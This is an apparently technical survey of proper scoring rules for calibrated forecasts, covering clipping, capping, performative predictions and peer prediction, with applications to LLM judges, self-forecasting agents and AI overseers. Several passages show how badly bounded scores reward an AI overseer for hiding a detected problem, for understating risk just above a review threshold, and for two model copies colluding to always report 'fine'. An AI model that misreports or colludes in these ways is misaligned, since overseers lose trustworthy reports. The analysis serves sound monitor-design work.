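| LLMBar | 419 | 53 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

Weak judges can help because their disagreement shows which pairs are difficult. A judge that is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided the program reverses its votes. The paper proves that if the program is given the judges' reliability, adding a judge never raises the lowest achievable expected loss.

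That result still holds under clipping or capping, since the program can always ignore the extra vote. But clipping can keep the vote from improving the score. With the paper's floor of 0.001, this happens when a judge's vote only separates a 0.05% risk from a 0.005% risk, even though that distinction could save an operator a lot of money.

The reported losses are hard to reconcile with the judges' accuracy. A probability on the wrong side of 50% gives a loss of at least 0.693 nats, so with an average loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench, at most 2.3% of pairs can have such mistakes. Before recalibration, the full panel picked the wrong answer in 26% of pairs. Recalibration mostly stretches or shifts the panel's probabilities, which would not normally remove so many errors.

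If nearly all the correct answers had the same label, such as "first answer", recalibration could lower the losses just by learning that label. The results for a simple majority vote fit this explanation. Its losses on three of the benchmarks ranged from 0.35 to 0.63 before recalibration and from 0.020 to 0.023 afterwards. Unless someone rules this out, the experiments are weak evidence that large panels of judges produce accurate probabilities.

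They are even weaker evidence about rare failures. On RewardBench 2, the full panel's total loss over about 930 test pairs was roughly 5 nats, less than the 6.9 nats that a single wrong forecast at the limit would add. A test with so few confident mistakes can't show whether a reported risk of 0.1% is accurate.

### Scoring an agent throughout a task

An overseer can avoid adding up many small risks by forecasting the result of the whole task. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* scores forecasts of this kind. At each step, an agent reports the probability that it will eventually succeed. The method averages the log scores of these reports, giving early steps more weight because there is still time to intervene. The tasks had limits of 7 to 50 steps.

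The paper's floor of 10⁻⁶ is low enough for the review example, but it strongly affects the average score of an overconfident agent.

The researchers ran the language model Gemma 4 31B on customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench. It succeeded in 44% of the 201 completed runs, but its stated confidence clustered at 90%, 95% and 100%. Its average log loss was 6.35 nats, while a constant forecast of 44% would have had a loss of 0.69. Recalibration turned those three confidence levels into 33%, 34% and 47%, and the loss fell to 0.68. The chance that a successful run received more confidence than a failed one hardly changed, going from 62% to 61%.

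Most of the 5.67-nat improvement comes from the choice of floor. If the reports on failed runs were all either 95% or 100%, about 78% of their weight must have been on 100% to produce a loss of 6.35. Under that assumption, the original loss would have been about 3.4 nats with a floor of 0.001 and about 2.4 with a floor of 0.01. With either floor, the agent would still have done far worse than the constant forecast, so it would still have looked overconfident, though less so.

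Unfinished tasks cause a different problem. In a set of 500 online shopping tasks, 163 ended with a known result, 145 reached the step limit and 192 stopped because the program couldn't read the agent's output. The researchers left out the unreadable runs, and their simpler method counted those that reached the limit as failures. They note that this rewards an agent for forecasting the chance of an *observed* success. If some unfinished runs would have succeeded, that chance is lower than the actual chance of success.

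They checked how much this matters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches. They resumed 87 runs that had reached the limit, up to ten times each. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded, but about two thirds of the runs failed every time they were resumed.

The same thing happens to an overseer if some harm goes unnoticed. Suppose people discover only half of all incidents, and the rest are recorded as harmless. An overseer that believes an action has a 0.016% chance of causing harm then scores best by reporting 0.008%. The operator releases the action, although a review would have been cheaper. Lowering the floor does not correct this.

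### Penalties for answering below a confidence threshold

Some schemes don't ask for a probability. They tell a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and otherwise to abstain. Tan and colleagues describe a rule of this kind from Kalai and colleagues (2026). A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right expects

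p − (1 − p) t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

The penalty for a wrong answer grows quickly with the threshold, so a developer might cap it. If the largest penalty is M, no threshold above M/(1 + M) has its intended effect. With a cap of 9, that limit is 0.9.

| Stated threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Effective threshold with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
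| 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 90% | 9 | 90% |
| 99% | 99 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 90% |

Suppose a user asks for 99% confidence and the model is 95% sure. Without the cap, answering has an expected score of −4 points. With the cap, the expected score is half a point, so the model answers. The user accepted a 1% risk of error on each answer but could get answers with a risk of almost 10%.

The developer can limit the penalty without changing the threshold t by multiplying every reward and penalty by 1 − t. A right answer then earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so no reward or penalty exceeds 1. But at a threshold of 99%, a right answer earns only 0.01 points, and a reward for something else, such as correct formatting, could easily outweigh it.

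Tan and colleagues show how to turn this rule into a reward for stated confidence. A model that states a confidence of q counts as having answered at every threshold below q and abstained at the others, and its reward is a weighted sum of the results. If threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². The weights shrink fast enough to keep the total bounded, so the reward needs no cap. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train for both correctness and calibration.

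A developer who nevertheless caps each cost at 9 before adding them up will reward false certainty. For thresholds above 90%, raising the stated confidence past t changes the expected reward at a rate of

2(1 − t)(10p − 9).

This is positive whenever p is above 90%, so every model with a belief above 90% does best by claiming 100%. It gains at most 0.0015 points by doing so, whereas the model with a 95% belief gains half a point by ignoring the 99% threshold. Capping the penalty therefore creates a much stronger incentive to overstate confidence when a scheme uses a single high threshold than when it averages over all of them. Tan and colleagues trained models on rewards without such a cap, so how a model would respond to one is unknown.

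### When a forecast changes what happens

The discussion so far assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome. But if a newspaper's AI predicts a bank run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts of this kind and calls a report honest if it equals the probability of the event once people have seen the report.

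Their main result is that, for any strictly proper rule, there are situations in which another report has a better expected score than the only honest one. A forecaster can gain by making the outcome more predictable, even if its report is then slightly wrong.

Suppose a report is honest only at 80%, where it matches the actual probability, and each percentage point added to the report raises that probability by 0.3 points. Under the log score, the report with the best expected score is 88.8%, which makes the actual probability 82.6%. Under the Brier score, it is 100%, which makes the actual probability 86%.

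The two rules differ because of how they treat reports near certainty. If a is the influence of the report (0.3 here), and the best report q is strictly between 0 and 1, setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives

- log score: q − actual probability = a q(1 − q) ln(q/(1 − q)),
- Brier score: q − actual probability = a(q − ½).

Under the log score, the error is at most 0.224a, or 6.7 percentage points in this example, and it shrinks to zero as the report approaches 0% or 100%. Under the Brier score, it can reach a/2, or 15 points.

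Oesterheld and colleagues see another advantage in the log score. Under the Brier score, the best report is often exactly 0% or 100% when the actual probability is neither, so the error in log-odds is infinite. The log score keeps this error finite, because a report of 0% or 100% would risk an infinite penalty. It can still understate small risks. When the log score's best report is above 50%, the event is more likely to fail than the report suggests by a factor of

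1 + a q ln(q/(1 − q)).

If a forecaster with an influence of 0.3 reports a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the actual chance it has left is about five in a million.

A limit on the score can remove this protection. Suppose the only honest report is 95% and the influence is again 0.3. With a floor of 0.01, the best reports are as follows:

| Score | Best report | Actual probability after that report |
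|---|---|---|
| Log, no limit | 98.1% | 95.9% |
| Log, report clipped | 100% | 96.5% |
| Log, penalty capped | 100% | 96.5% |
| Brier | 100% | 96.5% |

Clipping fails when a forecast affects the outcome, even though it keeps log loss proper for ordinary forecasts. The clipped rule scores 99% and 100% identically, but readers respond to them differently. Raising the report from 99% to 100% raises the actual probability from 96.2% to 96.5%, which improves the expected score by 0.014 nats. The forecaster is therefore no longer indifferent between reports in the flat region and prefers the end that makes its forecast more likely to come true. With a floor of 0.001, the best report in this example goes back to 98.1%.

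Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes/no events, some scoring rules bring the best report as close to honesty as a designer wants if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. These rules don't need infinite penalties, but they penalize misreports far more at some probabilities than at others. If the influence can be as large as 1 and the error must be at most 0.7 percentage points, a small misreport near two thirds would lower the forecaster's expected score about 130,000 times as much as one near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

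They also suggest changing what the forecaster optimises. Training could hold the actual probability fixed while finding the best report, then update the probability and repeat. A forecaster trained this way never gets credit for changing the outcome, and under suitable conditions it settles on an honest report.

This method can also fail under a cap. Suppose the honest report is 98%, the influence is 0.3 and the cap has a floor of 0.01. With the probability held fixed at 98%, the best report is 100%. Reporting 100% raises the actual probability to 98.6%, but 100% is still the best report at that probability, so the process stays at 100%. If the scorer clips the report instead, the process stays at 98%.

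Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers audits as a remedy. In this model, a forecaster faces an expected penalty that grows with the gap between its report and the original probability. Chan proves that under any strictly proper rule, however large the penalty, the honest report is best for the forecaster only if the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

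Audits can still reduce the error. In the example where 95% is the honest report, scored with the Brier score, an expected audit penalty of five times the squared gap between the report and 95% lowers the best report from 100% to 97.5%. A penalty of twenty times the squared gap lowers it to 95.7%. Chan also shows that a flat payment combined with audits makes honesty optimal, because the forecaster then has nothing to gain from the score. But the auditor must know something about the original probability, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

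None of this is observed AI behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters that maximise their expected score perfectly. Across 948 randomly generated patterns of influence, with five outcomes and the Brier score, the reports were on average 0.10 away from the actual probabilities. Chan's numerical results also come from calculating the best report. A model trained only on past events may never learn to use its influence, because its forecasts never affected those events.

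An overseer's forecasts affect outcomes because people use its reports to decide which actions to stop. Suppose a review prevents the harm and the scorer records "no harm". An overseer that believes an action has a 50% chance of causing harm loses 0.693 nats if it reports 50%. If it reports 0.011%, just above the threshold for a review, the operator still stops the action and the overseer loses only 0.0001 nats. Its best report is therefore about 0.011% for every action that needs stopping, and reviewers can't tell which cases are urgent. The operator can fix this by scoring the overseer on whether the reviewer finds that the action *would* have caused harm.

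### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Sometimes nobody can establish whether an answer was wrong, even afterwards. Peer prediction schemes can still pay people in these cases, based on how well their reports predict what someone else reports.

Suppose two AI overseers examine the same answer separately, and each reports either "problem" or "fine". The scheme forecasts a 2% chance that the second overseer will report "problem" if the first does, and a 0.1% chance if the first reports "fine". The first overseer receives the log score of that forecast. If the second overseer is honest and both probabilities are correct, the first does best by being honest too, because the log score is strictly proper.

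With a floor of 0.01, a first overseer that has seen a problem can expect the following losses in nats.

| Score | Reports "problem" | Reports "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Log, no limit | 0.098 | 0.139 |
| Log, forecast clipped | 0.098 | 0.102 |
| Log, penalty capped | 0.098 | 0.093 |

Under the cap, an overseer that has found a problem gets a better expected score by hiding it. The overseer never states a probability, but it can choose the report that the scheme converts into the more extreme forecast.

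Honesty is still optimal with clipping in this example, but its advantage falls from 0.041 nats to 0.004. If both forecasts were below 1%, clipping would make them identical, and the overseer would have no reason to report honestly or even to examine the answer. If overseers could choose among three or more reports, clipping each probability separately could also reward dishonesty, as in the election example.

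Even without a limit, an overseer does best by being honest only if its partner is honest too. If both overseers report "fine" every time, each loses 0.001 nats per answer, compared with an average of about 0.008 when both are honest. Two copies of the same model might easily settle on this strategy, since whatever leads one to it is likely to lead the other to it. The operator could discourage this by having people check a random sample of the answers and scoring both overseers against the results.

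## Which bounded rules keep the honest report strictly best?

A bounded scoring rule can still make the honest report strictly best, as the Brier score does. A designer who wants to limit the worst loss therefore doesn't have to accept the flat regions that come with clipping.

The threshold weights w(c) show how much choice the designer has. A report that is as wrong as possible leads to a mistake at every threshold c, which costs 1 − c for a report of 0% and c for a report of 100%. The two costs add up to 1, so

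worst loss for 0% + worst loss for 100% = ∫ w(c) dc, with c running from 0 to 1.

A limit on the losses thus limits the total weight that the designer can divide among the thresholds. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds gets some weight. The total weight is 2 for the Brier score and infinite for log loss.

### The beta family

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, introduced a family of rules with two parameters, α and β, and the weight

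w(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

Lowering α puts more weight on thresholds near 0, and lowering β puts more on thresholds near 1. With α = β = 1 the rule is half the Brier score, and as both parameters fall to zero it approaches log loss. If both parameters are positive, the rule is strictly proper and its worst losses are finite. These losses are B(α, β + 1) for a report of 0% when the event happens and B(α + 1, β) for a report of 100% when it doesn't, where B(a, b) is the integral of c^(a−1) (1 − c)^(b−1) from 0 to 1.

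*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* tested Beta(2,4), a lopsided member of the family, on AI agents that forecast their own success. The paper recommends setting α below β to emphasise overconfident forecasts of success, but near certainty this setting penalises them less than overconfident forecasts of failure. Under Beta(2,4), an agent that reports 100% and fails loses 1/60, while one that reports 0% and succeeds loses 1/30. Thresholds above 90% carry only about 0.05% of the total weight, so an agent with a 90% chance of success adds only 0.0000005 to its average loss by claiming certainty. An agent with a 10% chance adds about 300 times as much by claiming it will certainly fail.

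Beta(2,4) penalises an agent that claims 40% when its true chance is 10%. But the agents in the customer-service tests mostly claimed 90% or more, and a designer worried about claims that high should reverse the parameters to Beta(4,2).

The choice of rule sometimes changed the result. In one test on HotpotQA, the researchers cut three quarters of the completed runs short and scored them as failures. The average score improved by 0.056 under the log score and 0.007 under the Brier score, but got worse by 0.002 under Beta(2,4), a change of nearly a third of that rule's average loss. On the shopping tasks, the score moved in the same direction under all three rules for every confidence signal tested. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, used the beta family to score forecasts of world events and found that conclusions varied greatly from rule to rule. They think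 earlier studies found little difference because those studies compared only a few popular rules.

### A log-like rule with a finite worst loss

To keep log loss's behavior for ordinary probabilities, a designer can use its weights between ε and 1 − ε and hold them constant outside that range at 1/(ε(1 − ε)), their value at the limits. For ε = 0.01, that value is about 101. Clipping instead sets the outer weights to zero.

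Adding up the decision losses gives the rule itself. For a report q between 1% and 99%, it is ordinary log loss minus a constant of 0.005 nats. For a report above 99%, the loss is

50.5 (1 − q)² if the event happens,
4.600 + 50.5 (q² − 0.9801) if it does not.

Reports below 1% mirror these. Beyond the limits, the rule is therefore the Brier score multiplied by 50.5, apart from a constant for each outcome. A correct report of 100% loses nothing, and a wrong one loses

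ln((1 − ε)/ε) + 1/(1 − ε) ≈ 5.6 nats.

Clipped log loss with the same floor has a worst loss of 4.6 nats, so filling in the outer weights raises the worst loss by almost exactly one nat, as it does for any small floor.

With several possible outcomes, the scorer can treat each as a yes/no question and add up the losses, which keeps the rule strictly proper. If a model also gets a point for each right answer, the rule's weight should be at most 1/5.6, or about 0.18, so that the model can never gain by deliberately answering wrong.

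### How much incentive is left near certainty?

A designer can make a proper rule strictly proper while raising its worst loss by much less than one nat. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) points out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes any proper rule strictly proper. Adding a hundredth of the Brier score to clipped log loss raises the worst loss by only 0.01. But a forecaster who believes 99.9% and reports 99.99% then has an expected regret of 0.000000008, which is too small to influence anyone.

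The next table shows the expected regret for two exaggerations under five rules. The Brier score's regret is in its own units, and the others are in nats or on a comparable scale.

| Rule | Worst loss | Believes 90%, says 95% | Believes 99.9%, says 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, no limit | infinite | 0.021 | 0.0014 |
| Log loss, clipped at 1% and 99% | 4.6 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Log-like rule, ε = 0.01 | 5.6 | 0.021 | 0.00004 |
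| Beta(0.2, 0.2) | 4.75 | 0.012 | 0.00027 |
| Brier score | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0000008 |

Suppose a forecaster believes 99.9%, but saying 99.99% would win her a client's approval, which is worth 0.0001 to her. That gain outweighs her regret under the log-like rule and the Brier score, although both are strictly proper. Her regret is larger than the gain under Beta(0.2, 0.2), even though its worst loss is lower than the log-like rule's. Its weight keeps rising towards 0 and 1, but its incentives are weaker than the log-like rule's over most of the scale. For example, its regret for saying 95% instead of 90% is about half as large.

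The same differences appear in training. When the earlier classifier reports 99.99% but the true rate is 95%, the gradient with respect to the log-odds pushes the report back towards 95%. This gradient is about a sixth as large under Beta(0.2, 0.2) as under ordinary log loss, and a hundredth as large under the log-like rule.

Multiplying a rule by a constant helps when the score competes with some other reward, but it doesn't make a test more informative. On a test where every event is 99.9% likely, the log-like rule distinguishes these two forecasters no better than the Brier score does, because the two rules differ only in scale beyond 99%. If the difference between 99.9% and 99.99% matters, the floor should be lower. With ε = 0.0001, the log-like rule has the full regret of 0.0014 nats and a worst loss of 10.2 nats.

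### Repairing an improper rule

A designer can repair an improper rule with Brehmer and Gneiting's construction. The scorer replaces each stated belief with the report that has the best expected score under that belief, so the forecaster gains nothing by misstating what she believes.

If the log score's penalty is capped at ln 100, claiming certainty is best for any belief above 97.3%. The repaired rule therefore scores a report of 98% as if it were 100%, and it doesn't change the scores for reports between 2.7% and 97.3%. Someone who believes 98% can now report 98% and get the same score as for claiming certainty.

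The repaired rule is proper, but it gives all reports above 97.3% the same score. Plain clipping at 1% and 99% has the same worst loss, and its reports tie only above 99%, so it is the better choice. The repaired rule takes roughly the weight that clipped log loss spreads between 97.3% and 99% and puts all of it at 97.3%.

Whether a repaired rule is strictly proper depends on whether different beliefs have different best reports. Suppose the loss is the size of the error cubed, |q − y|³. Someone who believes 90% then does best to report 75%. Brehmer and Gneiting derive the best reports for rules of this kind when the forecast concerns a quantity, and the same calculation covers a yes/no event:

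best report = 1 / (1 + √((1 − p)/p)).

No two beliefs lead to the same report, so the repaired rule is strictly proper. Its maximum loss is 1, the same as the Brier score's, but a forecaster who believes 99.9% and reports 99.99% has an expected regret of 0.00003, about 40 times as much as under the Brier score. Near 50%, the rule penalizes small misreports less than the Brier score does.

The method fails if no best report exists. One of Brehmer and Gneiting's examples divides the squared error of a forecast by the variance the forecaster claims. The forecaster can always improve the expected score by claiming a larger variance, so there is no best report for the scorer to substitute. With an upper limit on the variance, the method works and gives ordinary squared error, up to a constant factor.

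de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, conclude that repair is not a reliable way to keep a rule strictly proper when an evaluator cares about only some outcomes. They prefer to merge all the other outcomes into one before scoring. In their example, a vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and drawing the silver ball wins a car. Jim guesses that there are one, four and one of each colour, while Pam guesses two, one and three. Pam's expected log score is 0.20 nats better, even though Jim has the chance of winning exactly right. After merging orange and blue, Jim leads by 0.07 nats.

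Merging unlikely answers doesn't make the log score bounded, but it can bring small probabilities back inside a clipping range. For example, ten answers at 0.9% each become a single "other" answer at 9%. The designer has to fix the groups in advance, and the system no longer has any incentive to tell the ten answers apart.

### Paying for effort when payments are limited

So far we have assumed that the forecaster already has a belief. If forming one takes effort, a designer may care more about making that effort worthwhile than about small errors in her report.

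Li and colleagues consider a forecaster who can either report a known prior probability or do some work and report a better-informed one. They look for the proper rule with payments between 0 and 1 that maximises the expected gain from working. For a yes/no event, the best rule's payment depends only on the outcome and which side of the prior the report falls on. With a prior of 50%, it pays 1 if the report is on the correct side of 50% and 0 otherwise.

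Suppose work would move the forecaster's estimate from 50% to either 90% or 10%, with equal chances. Her expected payment rises by 0.40 under this rule, by 0.16 if she receives 1 minus her Brier score, and by 0.07 under the log-like rule scaled to the same range. If the work would move her estimate only to 51% or 49%, her expected payment rises by 0.01 under this rule and by 0.0001 under the Brier score. The Brier score can therefore be arbitrarily far from the best rule for a known prior. Li and colleagues show that it is always within a constant factor of the best a designer can do without knowing the prior.

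Like zero–one loss, the single-threshold rule suits only a designer who wants to know which way the evidence points.

Li and colleagues found that averaging scores across several questions can remove most of the incentive to gather information. Suppose a student grades a classmate's work on ten criteria, each with a prior of 50%, and careful reading has a 10% chance of revealing the right mark on each. Careful reading raises the student's expected score by 0.05 if the teacher averages the ten scores, but by about 0.33 if the student can choose which criterion counts. The gain is larger because the student has a 65% chance of being sure of at least one mark.

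The answer changes if the designer limits only the average payment. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, require the expected payment for an honest report to stay between 0 and 1 and look for a rule that works even for the least favourable kind of information. They show that the quadratic score (the Brier score with its sign reversed) is optimal in a general model of forecasters with large samples. The log score is optimal for someone who learns a coin's bias by flipping it repeatedly, but a limit on every payment would rule it out.

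Neyman also studies a forecaster who pays for each flip of a coin to learn its bias, and stops when another flip isn't worth the cost. Neyman scales the rules so that they pay the same on average to someone who knows the bias, then compares how precise the final forecast is when flips are cheap. For average squared error, the log score reaches 99% of the best possible precision on Neyman's index, and the quadratic score reaches 95%. The quadratic score does better if large errors matter much more than small ones. In the extreme case where only the largest errors count, the best rule has the same weights as Beta(2,2), up to scale. This rule is strictly proper, but Neyman notes that it gives a forecaster little reason to distinguish 98% from 99%.

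All these results assume that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success and is paid 100 × (1 − her Brier score). An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which she expects to average 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, so she reports 50% if she dislikes risk enough.

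Liu and Saona show how to adjust the payments when the designer knows exactly how risk-averse the forecaster is, assuming a standard model of risk aversion. If the designer doesn't know, a rule that is proper at every level of risk aversion can reveal little more than which outcome the forecaster thinks is more likely. They note that a lottery over fixed prizes can still elicit exact probabilities. A score between 0 and 1 can serve as the forecaster's chance of winning a single prize, so she wants the highest expected score however much she dislikes risk. This requires a bounded rule, because an unbounded log score can't be turned into a probability.

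### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no forecasts, with no decision that depends on probabilities beyond the floor | Log loss with the report clipped | No incentive beyond the limits |
| Preventing numerical errors in a program | Log loss clipped at a tiny floor, such as 10⁻¹⁵ | A few huge losses can still dominate the average |
| General forecasts with several outcomes | Brier score | Very weak near certainty |
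| Ordinary forecasts where readers also rely on reports above 99% | Log-like rule or Beta(0.2, 0.2) | Higher worst loss, or weaker incentives in the middle |
| An overseer whose review threshold is 0.01% | Log-like rule with a floor of 0.0001 or lower | Worst loss of at least 10.2 nats |
| One kind of error matters more than the other | Beta family with unequal parameters | Easy to set the wrong way round |
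| One known decision threshold | Decision loss at that threshold | Reveals only which side the belief is on |
| Rewarding work that improves on a known prior | Single-threshold rule at the prior | Reveals only which side the belief is on |
| Paying people who may dislike risk | Brier score converted into a chance of a fixed prize | Small differences in score barely change the chance of winning |
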